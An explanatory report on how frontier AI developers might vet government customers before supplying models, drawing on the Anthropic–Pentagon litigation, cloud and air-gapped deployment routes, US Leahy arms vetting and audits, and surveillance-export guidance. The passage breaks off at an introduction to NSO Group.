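# Due diligence on a government customer's governance before supplying frontier AI

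## What a supplier needs to know about a government customer

Governance due diligence is a supplier's inquiry, before and during supply, into the government agency that will use its product. Suppliers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, are usually developers such as Anthropic or OpenAI. The customer may be a ministry, an army, a police force or an intelligence service. The inquiry covers the law that binds the agency, the bodies that oversee it, the people in charge, and the records that would let someone check how it uses the model. Arms exporters and surveillance firms had to ask such questions long before AI developers did. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models only since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By early 2026,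 the company and the Pentagon were openly disputing what limits a supplier may set.

Suppose an interior ministry asks for a model that can search seized phones. Investigators would type questions in ordinary language, and the model would answer them from the phones' messages and app databases. Forensic Focus' *Agentic AI For Digital Investigations* (2026) introduces such a tool, Genesis, from the phone-forensics company Cellebrite, and describes it as helping investigators stay within the scope of a warrant. Police have decent reasons to want one. The University of Warwick describes a pilot with Dorset Police, in the south of England, that explores using AI to triage digital evidence to shrink backlogs and reduce the need to keep victims' phones.

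The ministry could copy its request word for word from that pilot and intend a very different use. The supplier cannot tell from the request whose phones officers will search. They may belong to burglary suspects, victims, or activists against whom the police later take no action, as Kishtwari (2026) reports from Manchester in *Revealed*. The request also doesn't show whether a judge must approve each search, whether the software logs what officers ask it, who reads the logs, or what happened to the last officer who searched a journalist's phone without cause.

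A supplier needs to know what legal limits apply to a government customer's use of AI. In the United States, police generally need a warrant to search a phone under *Riley v. California*, a 2014 Supreme Court decision cited by Wentz (2026) in *Digital Evidence and the Law Update*, a training handout for military lawyers. Even with a warrant, says Jennifer Granick of the American Civil Liberties Union, quoted in Techdirt's *Cellebrite Dumps AI Into Its Cell Phone-Scraping Tool*, officers may review only information for which they have probable cause, and may not search the rest on a hunch. A tool that answers any question about a phone makes searching on a hunch very easy. Another country's ministry may work under a rule like the one Granick describes or under no rule at all, and a supplier could not tell which from its request.

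### Four questions about the agency

Governance due diligence sorts these unknowns under four heads, the objects of assessment.

*Legal limits.* The supplier needs to know what the law forbids the agency to do with the model. For the phone tool, it needs to know the exceptions (emergencies, national security, border searches) as well as the rule, because an agency may do most of its searches under an exception.

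A supplier needs to know which oversight body outside the agency, such as a court, legislature, inspector general or data-protection authority, can examine the agency's conduct and make it stop. That body can do little if it never learns of the conduct. A Techdirt commentator guesses, without giving figures, that there is almost no chance American magistrates learn that AI will do the searching when police ask for a warrant to search a phone. A supplier could get an answer for its own customer by asking the ministry whether the oversight body is told about such uses of AI.

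A supplier needs to know whether the agency's use of the model can be audited. An audit requires records, access to them, and staff with the skill to read them. Police may keep no log of what officers type into the model, even in a country with strict laws and an active parliament.

*Leadership.* Who gives the orders, and what have they done with the powers they already hold?

All four concern the agency. Whether searching seized phones is an acceptable use of a model, and on what conditions, is a separate assessment, which agencies often make for themselves. The UK government's *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI) factsheet* lists what chief officers need to weigh before they adopt a system, including cost, accuracy, user training, lawfulness, ethics and public acceptance. The list is sensible for judging a tool, but it does not cover whether the force itself is fit to hold it.

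The model's reliability is a separate matter from the agency's conduct. Sharma, Ghawaly and colleagues (2025) warn in *ForensicLLM* that hallucinations, fluent statements with no basis in the data, could compromise the use of language models in forensic work. Better models reduce that problem but do not answer the questions about the agency, because a more accurate model will find more dissidents if the ministry is hunting for them.

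Suppliers have three harms to worry about. The most familiar is unlawful or abusive use, and some abuse is legal. In correspondence quoted by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic argued to the Pentagon that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". If so, a customer's planned use may pass a legal check only because the legislature has not yet updated the law.

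High-stakes uses of AI can go wrong without anyone intending harm. For example, a model could misread a joke as a threat, and an officer who trusts its summary could detain someone overnight. An expert quoted in 404 Media's *Cellebrite Is Using AI to Summarize Chat Logs and Audio* complained that it is often impossible to trace an AI system's conclusion back to the information behind it, which would leave the detained person with little to contest. The agency's ability to audit its use of AI matters most here, because an agency that cannot reconstruct a mistake will probably repeat it.

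The third harm is use that entrenches a leader, such as turning the same phone tool on opposition organisers or on the judges hearing an election dispute. The evidence for this harm is thin. The court's order cites a January 2026 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism" and called for a hard line against abuses within democracies. That is a supplier's forecast, and the order cites no observed case to support it. Still, reading ten thousand phones used to take many officers, any of whom might refuse or talk to a newspaper, and a leader who needs fewer officers because of AI runs less of that risk. Legal limits protect least against this harm, since a leader that strong may be able to rewrite them. The supplier therefore has to rely more on what it can learn about the leadership and about whether courts have ruled against the government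 and been obeyed.

### How a government differs from other customers

When a company misuses a product, the supplier can sue under a law that neither of them wrote. A government customer differs most obviously in that it can change the law. Such changes are often routine. For example, Computer Weekly reports that the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, has proposed a new regime for how police process the digital material in a case. But a supplier's findings about legal limits can still go out of date, partly because of what the customer itself does.

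OpenAI tried to use its contract with the US Department of War (the current name for the Department of Defense) to guard against later changes in the law. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws as they stand today, so a later change would not widen the permitted uses. In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), the procurement scholar Tillipman replies that without the full agreement, the public cannot assess how anyone would interpret or enforce that provision.

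Even if the law doesn't change, a supplier may disagree with the government about what it permits. Tillipman writes that when a system is used, the government is "the first and often only interpreter" of what is lawful. This matters a good deal under an "any lawful use" term, which lets the government use a system for any lawful purpose, even if the supplier's usage policy (its own rules on permitted uses) prohibits it. Under ordinary US procurement contracts, the government can also order changes or end the contract at its convenience, while a contractor who objects must typically keep performing and seek relief later, usually in money. Much of the reporting suggests that the Pentagon's AI deals are "other transaction" agreements, which those rules don't cover and which give the supplier only the remedies it negotiated.

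A government can also classify facts a supplier needs, which can leave the supplier knowing much less about the government than the government knows about it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that a defence security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. Anthropic, however, cannot see what the Pentagon's users ask its model. Clearances only partly solve this problem, because cleared staff cannot freely share what they learn with uncleared colleagues, who may be the ones deciding whether to keep supplying the government.

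A government customer has coercive powers over the public, who cannot switch police forces the way someone wrongly rejected by a bank's model can try another bank. It can also coerce the supplier. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic that the US government might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply its models without its restrictions. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recounts that in June the US Commerce Secretary ordered the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models. An interior ministry outside the United States therefore depends on Washington's consent as well as the developer's. RUSI adds that developers have no common standard for access, so each one risks facing this pressure alone.

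Some of these facts are also reasons for a supplier to defer to the government, since an elected government answers to voters and courts in ways that a supplier does not. This accountability matters more for how the supplier should act on its findings than for whether it should investigate the customer.

### How the model reaches the agency

What a developer can do after the sale depends mostly on the route of supply. The table gives the usual position on each.

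| Route | What the developer sees | What it can update | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contract, on a cloud where the developer runs the controls | Traffic through its own controls | Model and filters | Single requests, or the whole service |
| Public cloud | Often nothing; the cloud provider may keep and review prompts | New models, offered through the provider | Little by itself; the provider can suspend access |
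| Integrator, on government systems | Nothing directly | Replacement models, after government testing | Future supply, if its contracts allow |
| Air-gapped deployment | Nothing | Whatever the customer carries in | Future supply only |

OpenAI's Pentagon agreement is the fullest public description of the direct route. OpenAI says it deploys only through the cloud and runs its own safety stack, the technical controls around a model such as trained refusals, filters and monitoring. It also says it can update the classifiers that look for forbidden uses, keep its security-cleared staff involved, and terminate the agreement if the government breaks the terms. By this account, OpenAI can check for itself whether the department has crossed a red line, a use the supplier will not permit even if it is lawful. But the account is OpenAI's own, and Tillipman points out that it leaves open whether the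 safety stack or the "any lawful use" term prevails when the stack blocks something the term allows.

A developer sees how an agency uses its model by running the controls itself. A direct contract gives the developer someone to complain to, but if the agency runs the model on its own machines, the developer sees no more than it would if it sold through a middleman.

When a model is supplied through a public cloud, the cloud provider takes over much of the monitoring from the developer. In September, Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), made Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 available in GovCloud, its region for US government and regulated customers. AWS's *Data retention* states that, as a general rule, prompts and answers for that model stay within AWS for up to 30 days, AWS may review them, and Anthropic does not receive them. The June 2026 version required customers using the earlier Fable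 5 to agree to share their prompts with Anthropic. Anthropic lost its view of this traffic within about half a year, so a risk assessment from June that relied on it would now be wrong.

The cloud provider also handles enforcement. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may email an account holder with questions if its automated checks suggest a violation, and it may suspend a customer who breaks the terms or fails to answer. Some eligible customers have an exemption, lasting until the end of 2026, under which AWS keeps none of their prompts. Monitoring can also differ in government regions. In 2025 Microsoft told users of OpenAI models in Azure Government that not all of its abuse monitoring was switched on there, and left them responsible for their own measures. A developer that sells through a cloud provider needs to ask what the provider checks in the region the agency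 will use.

An integrator is a contractor that builds the developer's model into its own product for the government. Our interior ministry might well buy its phone search this way, as part of a forensics package, and the developer might never learn the ministry's name. Tillipman notes that rights and restrictions may then be spread over several contracts, and that what the developer can demand depends on its contract with the integrator.

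The technical facts are unusually well documented because Anthropic and the Pentagon litigated them, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out most of them as undisputed. Commercial Claude has three layers of protection: training that shapes the model's behaviour, safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene, and the usage policy. The training remains part of the model wherever it is deployed. On Claude Gov, the version for national security users, the only real-time safeguard is a monitor that gives prompts a risk score. Anthropic cannot read the score, and it cannot affect the model. The usage policy becomes "a purely contractual limit". Once the model is in place, Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down, and any replacement must pass testing by the department and outside cloud providers before use.

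Air-gapped deployment, on a network cut off from the supplier, leaves the supplier with the least visibility and control. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* describes a product that includes AI services and runs on the customer's premises with no connection to Google. Google surveys the site for space, power, cooling and connectivity before installation, and new software arrives on a portable device such as a thumb drive. Once the system is installed, the supplier can withhold new versions but cannot remotely shut off the one in use. If an officer uses such a system to search a phone without a warrant, the only record will be in the agency's own logs, if it keeps any.

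## Arms sales: how states vet recipients and what audits found (1970s to 2026)

Governments that export weapons have vetted other governments as customers for decades, and since the 1970s some have been legally required to do so. Once a customer has a weapon, the seller can refuse to send more but cannot switch it off, so arms exporters do much of their checking before delivery. An AI developer faces a similar problem when its model runs on an air-gapped network. The American system is unusually easy for outsiders to assess because Congress's auditors and the departments' own inspectors general have examined its files.

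### The legal tests

Section 502B of the US Foreign Assistance Act, which dates from the mid-1970s, applies to whole countries. It bans security assistance to any government with "a consistent pattern of gross violations of internationally recognized human rights". Security assistance here includes arms sales and some export licences as well as gifts, and a separate clause restricts crime-control equipment for the police of such a country. The president can waive the ban by certifying that extraordinary circumstances justify the assistance. Administrations seldom need the waiver, because the ban takes effect only once officials conclude that the pattern exists, and they have little reason to conclude that about a partner they want to arm.

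Section 502B also judges a country as a whole, so it treats a riot squad that tortures detainees and a coastguard that rescues fishermen alike if they answer to the same government. In the 1990s Senator Patrick Leahy of Vermont sponsored budget provisions that applied the test to individual units. They have since become two permanent laws, one for the State Department's assistance and one for the Pentagon's. Under both, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Human Rights* (2025), the US may not assist a foreign security-force unit if the secretary in charge has credible information that the unit has committed a gross violation of human rights.

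Officials mainly look for torture, extrajudicial killing, enforced disappearance and rape under colour of law, meaning rape by someone using official authority. They treat any body that a state authorises to use force, including the power to search, detain or arrest, as a security force, so the laws cover police units as well as armies. "Credible information" is a low standard of proof. For the State Department's law, appropriations acts up to fiscal 2024 specified that the information need only support a reasonable belief that a violation occurred. Officials could not dismiss a report solely because its source had criticised US policy.

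The European Union's Common Position on arms exports, which has bound member states since 2008, requires national licensing authorities to assess each proposed export. They must refuse a licence if there is a clear risk that the recipient might use the equipment for internal repression or in serious violations of international humanitarian law (the law on conduct in war). Other criteria cover matters such as regional stability and the risk that the goods will end up with someone else. Each state makes its own decisions, but it must tell the others when it refuses a licence. If another state wants to approve essentially the same sale soon afterwards, it must consult the state that refused.

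The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since December 2014, sets two thresholds for refusing a transfer. Under Article 6, a state may not authorise a transfer if it knows at the time that the recipient would use the arms in genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. If Article 6 does not prohibit the transfer, Article 7 requires the exporting state to assess whether the arms could be used to commit or facilitate a serious violation of humanitarian or human rights law. The state must consider ways to reduce the risk and refuse if an "overriding" risk remains, a term the treaty does not define. The United States signed the treaty in 2013 but never ratified it.

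| Test | What officials judge | Threshold for refusal | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 502B | The country | A consistent pattern of gross violations | The president and the State Department |
| Leahy laws | The unit | Credible information about a past gross violation | The Secretary of State or of Defense |
| EU Common Position | The proposed export and its recipient | A clear risk of repression or serious violations | The exporting member state |
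| Arms Trade Treaty, Article 6 | The proposed transfer | Knowledge that the recipient would use the arms in atrocities | The exporting state |
| Arms Trade Treaty, Article 7 | The proposed transfer | An overriding risk, after steps to reduce it | The exporting state |

Leahy vetting examines what a unit has done, while the European and treaty tests depend on a forecast. Past conduct is easier to prove. A forecast can identify the risk from a new unit with no record, or from an old one about to receive a much more dangerous weapon, but it also makes it easier for an official who wants to approve the sale to conclude that the risk is not clear.

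### One Leahy case from nomination to decision

If a US embassy wants to send a police lieutenant on an American-funded course in digital forensics, its staff enter the nomination in INVEST, the State Department's vetting database. The department's Leahy law requires them to vet both the person and the person's unit whenever an individual is to receive assistance.

Consular, political and security staff at the embassy then check their records. If they find damaging information, they assess how credible it is. Most cases then go to Washington for further vetting, where the Bureau of Democracy, Human Rights, and Labor oversees the process.

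If nobody finds anything, the department approves the case and the lieutenant goes on the course. If a report of abuse needs more checking, the department suspends the case. The system automatically cancels suspended cases after 30 days without a resolution, according to NepYork's *U.S. Reports Low Rejection Rate in FY 2024 Security Aid Vetting*. If the department finds credible information that the unit committed a gross violation, it rejects the case. The embassy tells the host government and urges it to pursue those responsible. The department must also name the unit publicly, unless the secretary decides that disclosure would harm national security.

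A rejected unit can regain eligibility through what officials call remediation. For State Department assistance, the secretary of state must find that the unit's government is taking "effective steps" to hold the culprits accountable. The law covering Pentagon assistance uses stricter wording, "all necessary corrective steps".

Disbanding an abusive unit may leave many of the same officers armed and in service. Keith and Uppal (2025), of the advocacy group Human Rights First, describe a Salvadoran police unit with documented extrajudicial killings in 2017. US assistance reportedly continued until the government disbanded the unit in 2018. Several of its officers then moved to a new unit, which later received US support too. A vetter who checked only the new unit's name would have missed its connection to the old one.

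### Exceptions, sales and unknown recipients

The Pentagon has more freedom than the State Department to help a unit that has failed vetting. The Secretary of Defense may waive the ban on helping such units in extraordinary circumstances, after consulting the Secretary of State, and may make an exception for disaster relief or for humanitarian and national security emergencies. The Secretary of Defense must report any waiver or exception to Congress within 15 days. The law governing State Department aid has no such waiver.

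Leahy vetting has a much larger gap when the customer pays. The executive branch reads "assistance" in the Leahy laws as support that Congress has funded, so it does not apply them to foreign military sales, which run between governments, or to direct commercial sales by American companies. It does apply the State Department's law to grants that a partner spends on American weapons. A rich country's army can therefore buy missiles without the Leahy vetting that a poor country's police may go through for a week's training. Section 502B and the ordinary review of arms sales still apply to the richer buyer, but nobody has to check the record of the specific unit that will receive the weapons.

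Vetting is also hard when a government receives equipment in bulk and distributes it later, because there is no specific unit to enter in the database. Since 2022, Congress has required the State Department to regularly give such a government a list of its barred units, and the government must agree in writing not to pass the assistance to them.

Four major partners, Egypt, Israel, Jordan and Ukraine, receive aid this way. Drawing on an April 2025 audit, Keith and Uppal report that by February 2025 the department had barred eleven units in Ukraine, nine in Jordan, three in Egypt and none in Israel. The agreement makes the recipient responsible for enforcement, and it protects only against units that Washington has been willing to list.

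### What 96 rejections in 227,571 cases can show

In fiscal 2024 the State Department rejected about one case in 2,370 over gross violations of human rights. The full results below come from the department's annual report to Congress, as reported by NepYork.

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Approved | 222,358 |
| Rejected over gross violations of human rights | 96 |
| Rejected for other reasons | 186 |
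| Suspended for further human rights checks | 1,383 |
| Suspended for other reasons | 538 |
| Cancelled | 2,783 |
| Total completed | 227,571 |

(The outcomes add up to 227 fewer than the total, and NepYork does not account for the difference.)

The low rejection rate is weak evidence either that the vetting is a formality or that America's partners behave well. One reason is that rejections are only a small part of the refusals. Former officials told Keith and Uppal that the department suspends a unit when its own staff disagree about it, and formally rejects one only when they agree. With human rights suspensions included, the department held up or refused about one case in 154, roughly fifteen times the rejection rate, though it will have later approved some of the suspended cases.

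The rate also depends on whom embassies nominate. Staff who know that a unit has a terrible reputation have no reason to spend a month on its paperwork. Former officials say that thousands of units are ineligible, far more than 96 rejections a year would suggest, and embassies presumably never nominate most of them again. The annual count does not capture this deterrent effect, which supporters of the laws would hope for. It also counts cases rather than units, so a unit that sends many officers on courses may appear many times.

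None of this shows how many bad units pass. Vetters can reject a unit only on information that reaches them, and a village where soldiers killed people may have no reporter or lawyer to pass it on. Keith and Uppal cite a Philippine army unit that reportedly received US assistance in 2019, although four years earlier a fact-finding mission had documented its involvement in gross human rights violations against indigenous people. In 2022 the department opened a website where outsiders could report abuses. It took the site down in October 2025, according to Common Dreams. To estimate how many bad units pass, an auditor would have to investigate a random sample of approved units from scratch and count how many should have failed.

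The public list of barred units is not much help either. By May 2025 it had 113 names, and the latest instalment covered 2022. Mexico had the most entries, and many others were local police stations in Central America and the Caribbean. Several of the biggest recipients of American aid hardly appeared. The disclosure rules explain some of this, and politics may also play a part. Former officials say the public list can leave out barred units in the four partners that receive untraceable aid, as well as suspended units in any country.

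### The Israeli cases

Israel is the hardest test of whether officials will apply such a law to a close ally. In September 2024 the State Department's inspector general, State OIG (2024), announced a review of vetting in countries that have agreed to keep aid from barred units. Ukraine Oversight, a joint website of the inspectors general, lists the resulting classified report, dated 29 September 2025. The public has learned about it from the press and Congress.

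The inspector general found that Israeli units had committed "many hundreds" of potential violations in Gaza, which the department would need "multiple years" to review. Eleven senators quoted those words from the Washington Post in a November letter published by Senator Van Hollen's office (2025). A year later, Lawfare obtained a report from the department, and McBrien (2026), in *Newly Public IG Report Sheds Light on Biden Administration Arms Transfers*, put the backlog at more than 12 years. These are allegations awaiting review, and some may not be substantiated.

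The department handles them through a special body, the Israel Leahy Vetting Forum. According to Israel National News, which also drew on the Post's report, a single objection can halt aid in ordinary vetting, but the forum works by consensus. Common Dreams says the forum dates from 2020 and includes the US embassy in Jerusalem. The senators complained that the process involves more senior officials and takes longer than it does for other countries.

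The consensus rule probably matters more than the seniority of the officials involved. If officials disagree about a Honduran police station, it gets no aid until they resolve the disagreement, whereas an Israeli battalion keeps receiving aid in the meantime. Two groups of officials could therefore review the same evidence with equal care and still reach very different results.

The State Department responded in a statement to the Post, repeated by TRT World, that it "is aware of and complies with its legal obligations". In its favor, a state with working military courts should meet the remediation exception more often than one without them. In 2024, according to Keith and Uppal, the department took months to act on recommendations to bar five Israeli units, then decided that Israel had held all the violators to account and that the units were eligible. That explanation would be consistent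 with a low number of barred units, but it is much less consistent with a total of zero when hundreds of allegations are unreviewed.

Charles Blaha, who once ran the State Department office that implements the Leahy laws, doesn't think more staff would solve the problem. "What is lacking is the political will to stand up to Israel," he said in comments that the Daily Herald published. *Inspector General Report Shows State Department’s Unlawful “Israel Exception”* (Blaha, 2026) calls the arrangement unlawful. Blaha is a committed critic as well as an expert, and no court has ruled that it is unlawful, but the backlog and the consensus rule are on record, whatever the motives. The difficulty of tracing American bombs doesn't excuse the delay either, because, as the senators point out, the Leahy law applies to a gross violation whether or not the unit used a US weapon.

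### After delivery

End-use monitoring is the arms trade's second safeguard, after vetting. Recipients of US weapons promise to use them only for authorised purposes, keep them secure, and not transfer them without permission. American officials posted to embassies make at least one routine check each quarter, often while visiting a base for another reason. For the most sensitive items, they also make an enhanced check every year, inspecting the storage site and checking the inventory by serial number. One official told GAO (*U.S. Arms Transfers*, 2025) that they look for broken seals on missile containers and, if they find one, examine the missile for tampering.

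The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. For this audit, its staff reviewed records of incidents from January 2019 to February 2025, visited five countries and examined 12 incidents closely. They chose the 12 for variety, so their results can't be used to estimate rates for the whole system.

By February 2025 a Pentagon agency had 158 possible violations in its tracker. State Department officials, who are supposed to investigate them, had not clearly said which kinds the agency should report to them. Fifty-three cases were still open, and 23 of those had reached the State Department more than three years earlier. The tracker had no information on the status or findings of an investigation for nearly half of the incidents. The State Department had reported three violations to Congress since 2019, and it could not show that it had considered whether the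 law required it to report most of the others.

In one case, a US military vehicle had allegedly gone to a terrorist organisation in 2020. When GAO asked about the case five years later, the official responsible did not remember it. Another official had not investigated how an adversary obtained an anti-tank missile, even though its serial number was in the tracker. Staff told GAO that they kept no official records of such decisions and searched old emails to answer its questions.

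While the 12 selected incidents were under investigation, US officials approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the countries involved. Most of those sales may have been defensible, since an alleged violation can be as minor as having the wrong lock on a door. But embassy officials have to assess a buyer's reliability before a sale, and they could not easily find out what had happened in earlier incidents.

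In 2022 GAO found that the Pentagon's checks were not designed to detect weapons used for unauthorised purposes, so even diligent monitoring would miss much of this misuse. Counting the rifles in an armoury, for example, does not show how soldiers have used them. Twelve of the incidents in the tracker came to light through the news or social media, and recipients reported 15 themselves. Since 2022 the Pentagon has let partners in war zones count their own sensitive weapons and send in the results. Some monitoring officials told GAO that certain partners are less willing or able than others to report on themselves. A Pentagon official said that American staff, too, might not report badly stored night-vision devices for fear of disturbing relations with the partner.

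War also makes it harder to keep track of weapons. The Pentagon's inspector general audited $13.4 billion in security assistance to Israel. Compliance with enhanced monitoring fell from about 70% before October 2023 to 44% afterwards, according to the Libertarian Institute's *US Improperly Tracked Over Half of US Military Aid for Israel* (2025). Defense News (2025) reports that the auditors blamed staff shortages and changed conditions on the ground, and were mainly worried that hostile actors might obtain American technology. Enhanced monitoring exists largely to protect the weapons' secrets, so even full compliance would not have shown how Israel used them.

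In 2023 the State Department set up a separate process for harm to civilians, the Civilian Harm Incident Response Guidance. Officials were to check whether an American weapon was involved, assess the policy implications, including whether the incident might be a violation, and decide how to respond. According to GAO's *Human Rights* (2025), the department received 617 reports between August 2023 and December 2024 but had not completed an investigation into any that it considered credible. It accepted reports only from within the US government, although the UN and others had identified thousands of incidents in the Israel-Hamas war alone. The department told GAO that accepting outside allegations would be impractical.

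### The rules since 2025

President Biden tightened American arms-transfer policy in 2023, ruling out transfers when officials thought it more likely than not that the recipient would use the weapons in atrocities or serious violations of the law of war. He tightened it again in February 2024 with a memorandum, NSM-20, that required recipients of certain US-funded weapons to give written assurances that they would respect that law and not obstruct American humanitarian aid.

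The State Department's *Report to Congress under Section 2 of the National Security Memorandum* (2024) assessed seven countries at war. The department thought it reasonable to conclude that Israel had used American weapons in ways inconsistent with the law of war or with good practice in protecting civilians, but still accepted Israel's assurances as credible enough for supplies to continue.

President Trump rescinded NSM-20 in February 2025. In April he issued an executive order that restored his 2018 arms-transfer policy and directed agencies to speed up sales. The policy prohibits a transfer on atrocity grounds only if the United States actually knows, when it authorises the transfer, that the recipient will commit atrocities. In February 2026 Trump added an "America First Arms Transfer Strategy", which gives priority to American industry and to partners that spend on their own defence.

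The change is large on paper, because an official who doesn't look will rarely know. Its practical effect may have been smaller, since GAO found that the State Department had not paused any arms transfers as a result of the 2023 and 2024 policies.

Many of the people who did the vetting have also gone. The Congressional Research Service's *Democracy and Human Rights Promotion in the Trump Administration's Foreign Policy* (2026) reports that a 2025 reorganisation closed most offices of the State Department bureau that oversees Leahy vetting, including the regional offices that tracked human rights in individual countries. The Leahy laws remain in force, and Congress has asked the department to explain how the reorganisation changed the vetting. The department also cut several subjects from its annual country reports on human rights, including fair trials, privacy and freedom of assembly. Anyone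 who used those reports to judge a foreign police force would now have to look elsewhere for information on these subjects.

In December 2025 the department told GAO that it no longer implements the civilian-harm guidance. No statute required the guidance, and the department expected to have too few resources for it. A month later the department said that it still tracks incidents of civilian harm to inform its reviews of arms transfers. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) still listed oversight of security assistance as one of two areas that needed the department's prompt attention.

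Europe's formal tests have changed less. The EU amended its Common Position in April 2025 but kept the clear-risk test. Most of the change was in how governments applied their rules to Israel. In August 2025, Germany stopped approving exports that Israel could use in Gaza. It lifted the restriction in November, after a ceasefire.

Britain kept a clear-risk test of its own after leaving the EU. In September 2024 ministers found a clear risk and suspended about 30 of some 350 licences for Israel. Despite that finding, they still allowed exports of F-35 fighter parts to a shared international pool, saying they could not cut off Israel's share without disrupting other countries' fleets. In June 2025 the High Court rejected a challenge to that exemption and held that the decision belonged to ministers and Parliament.

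It is harder to tell whether any of these criteria change who receives arms. A fair test would compare similar recipients with better and worse records, before and after a rule took effect, and account for alliances, wars and money. The audits provide cruder evidence, including some refusals. Besides the Leahy suspensions, the State Department paused security assistance to one country after a confirmed unauthorised transfer and moved millions of dollars elsewhere. These decisions concerned single units, trainees and one aid programme. The same audits show that large sales to important partners went ahead while questions about earlier sales remained unresolved. Vetting seems likely to keep some abusive units out of American training courses but do little to change where most weapons go, though the audits were not designed to measure that.

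### What carries over to AI

A developer has no embassies or intelligence reports, and the Leahy laws do not require it to vet anyone. It can still adopt much of how states vet recipients, starting with the practice of judging specific units. A developer that asks only whether a country is a democracy will repeat the mistake of section 502B. Our interior ministry's phone-search tool will go to particular squads and their commanders, and the developer can ask which ones and name them in the contract. If the tool is supplied through an integrator that cannot say who the users will be, the obvious substitute is a list of excluded units. However, the Israeli and Egyptian numbers suggest that such a list can become very short when the supplier values the relationship.

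The developer should also decide beforehand what happens when its own reviewers disagree. If it keeps supplying the customer until everyone agrees to stop, the reviewers will have very little power, however good their research, because a sales team can almost always find someone who thinks the evidence is inconclusive. Holding supply until the objection is settled gives the reviewers some power.

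Contracts also need to define permitted uses clearly. GAO describes a case in which a partner may have used an aircraft for unauthorised purposes. The State Department found no violation because the sales agreement had not clearly defined the limits on the aircraft's use. A developer that sells a model for "administrative support" and later finds the customer using it to rank protesters will have the same difficulty establishing a violation.

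The four crimes that disqualify a recipient under Leahy vetting are a sensible test for supplying weapons or weapons training, but they fit AI models poorly. A police force could read the phones of every opposition organiser in the country without torturing or killing anyone, and it would normally pass. A developer supplying a model that searches and summarises needs its own list, with unlawful surveillance and political policing near the top. The developer can keep Leahy's low threshold of proof, since it cannot compel evidence and will seldom have more than credible reports.

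Counting hardly carries over to AI models. A missile has a serial number and sits in a sealed container, so an inspector can see when it is gone. The ministry's staff might use a model to translate witness statements in the morning and to draft a list of activists to arrest in the afternoon, and an inspector that evening would find the server exactly where it should be. Custody checks still help against theft or resale, but a developer most needs to know the purpose of each use, which is where the Pentagon's monitoring was weakest.

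A model's use is easier to monitor than a missile's because each use can leave a record of the request and the output, while a spent missile leaves no record of why a commander chose the target. These records help only if someone keeps them and is allowed to read them. A developer that runs its own controls on a cloud may learn more about a customer's conduct than an embassy official could by inspecting weapons. It can also cut off the service, so an early misjudgement does less harm than it would with weapons. On an air-gapped network the developer has neither advantage, and the agency's account of its own use is about as reliable as a partner's own weapons inventory in a war zone.

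Supplying a frontier model may be more like training foreign forces than selling them hardware. A lieutenant who learns digital forensics on an American course can use the skill for good or bad purposes back home, and nobody can inspect it by serial number or take it back. For training, Leahy vetting focuses on checking the lieutenant and the unit before the course begins. A developer is in much the same position if it can't see how its model is used after installation.

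## Surveillance technology: companies begin to vet governments (2011 to 2026)

The Leahy laws require American officials to check a foreign police unit before helping it, but a company selling software to the same unit had no comparable duty. That began to change in 2011, when the United Nations adopted its Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. The principles give companies a responsibility of their own, separate from any export licence a government may grant, although they are not a treaty and no court enforces them directly.

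Under the principles, companies should avoid causing or contributing to abuses. Ropes & Gray's *US State Department Issues Human Rights Compliance Guidance for Exporters of Surveillance* (2020) explains that companies should also try to prevent abuses directly linked to their products through a business relationship, even if they did not contribute to them. This second duty applies to a supplier whose customer is a secret police force. To meet it, a company needs a policy, a due diligence process and a way to help remedy harm it is involved in.

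### What the State Department told suppliers to ask

In September 2020 the US State Department turned these principles into detailed advice for American companies that sell to foreign governments. The advice applies to any product that can monitor, collect or exploit sensitive data about people, even if its maker didn't intend it for surveillance. The department's examples include data analytics, so the advice would almost certainly cover our interior ministry's phone-search tool.

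| Subject | What the supplier should find out | Red flags |
|---|---|---|
| The agency's record | Whether this agency has targeted journalists, minorities or critics, and how close it is to the security services | Past misuse of similar technology; continuing arbitrary detention of journalists or activists; conflict in the region |
| Laws | What officials may intercept or take from stored communications, and whether the government follows its own rules | Secret, vague or missing laws on access to communications; security laws that unduly restrict speech; rules that keep data inside the country |
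| Courts and oversight | Which bodies oversee surveillance, and how well the arrangement works in practice | No independent judge or other body to check how officials collect and share data |
| The product | Whether a buyer could misuse it without modifying it, and whether other suppliers offer the same thing | Reports that someone has misused a similar product |
| Other users | Whether resellers, contractors or other agencies will have access | Signs that the named buyer is not the only user |

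The State Department described its guidance as voluntary (US Department of State, *US State Department issues guidance on implementing UN Guiding Principles*, 2020). The guidance is loosely connected to binding rules, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the Commerce Department office that licenses exports, suggests it to companies that need to judge whether a sale raises human rights concerns.

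A red flag does not rule out a sale. The supplier is supposed to weigh it against everything else it knows, which is reasonable but gives a company that wants the contract plenty of discretion to go ahead. The questions also barely cover audit capacity, and a supplier could answer all of them without learning whether the agency keeps a log.

The advice on keeping control of the product is more demanding. According to Ropes & Gray's summary, a supplier should use licence keys that expire and, where practicable, provide access through the cloud instead of installing the product on the customer's premises. The contract should let the supplier cut the customer off at its sole discretion if it finds misuse. If the supplier receives a credible and significant complaint, it should disable the product or limit support while it investigates. It should also reassess the customer before each renewal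 and after political changes, and publish a summary of complaints at least once a year.

### How NSO Group scored its customers

NSO Group, an Israeli company, makes Pegasus, spyware that a government agency can install on a phone to read its contents. Few surveillance companies address human rights concerns, according to the Business & Human Rights Centre's *Opacity dominates high-risk surveillance industry as few companies address human rights concerns* (2026). NSO published its vetting method and some of the results, so its failure is the best known and the easiest to study.

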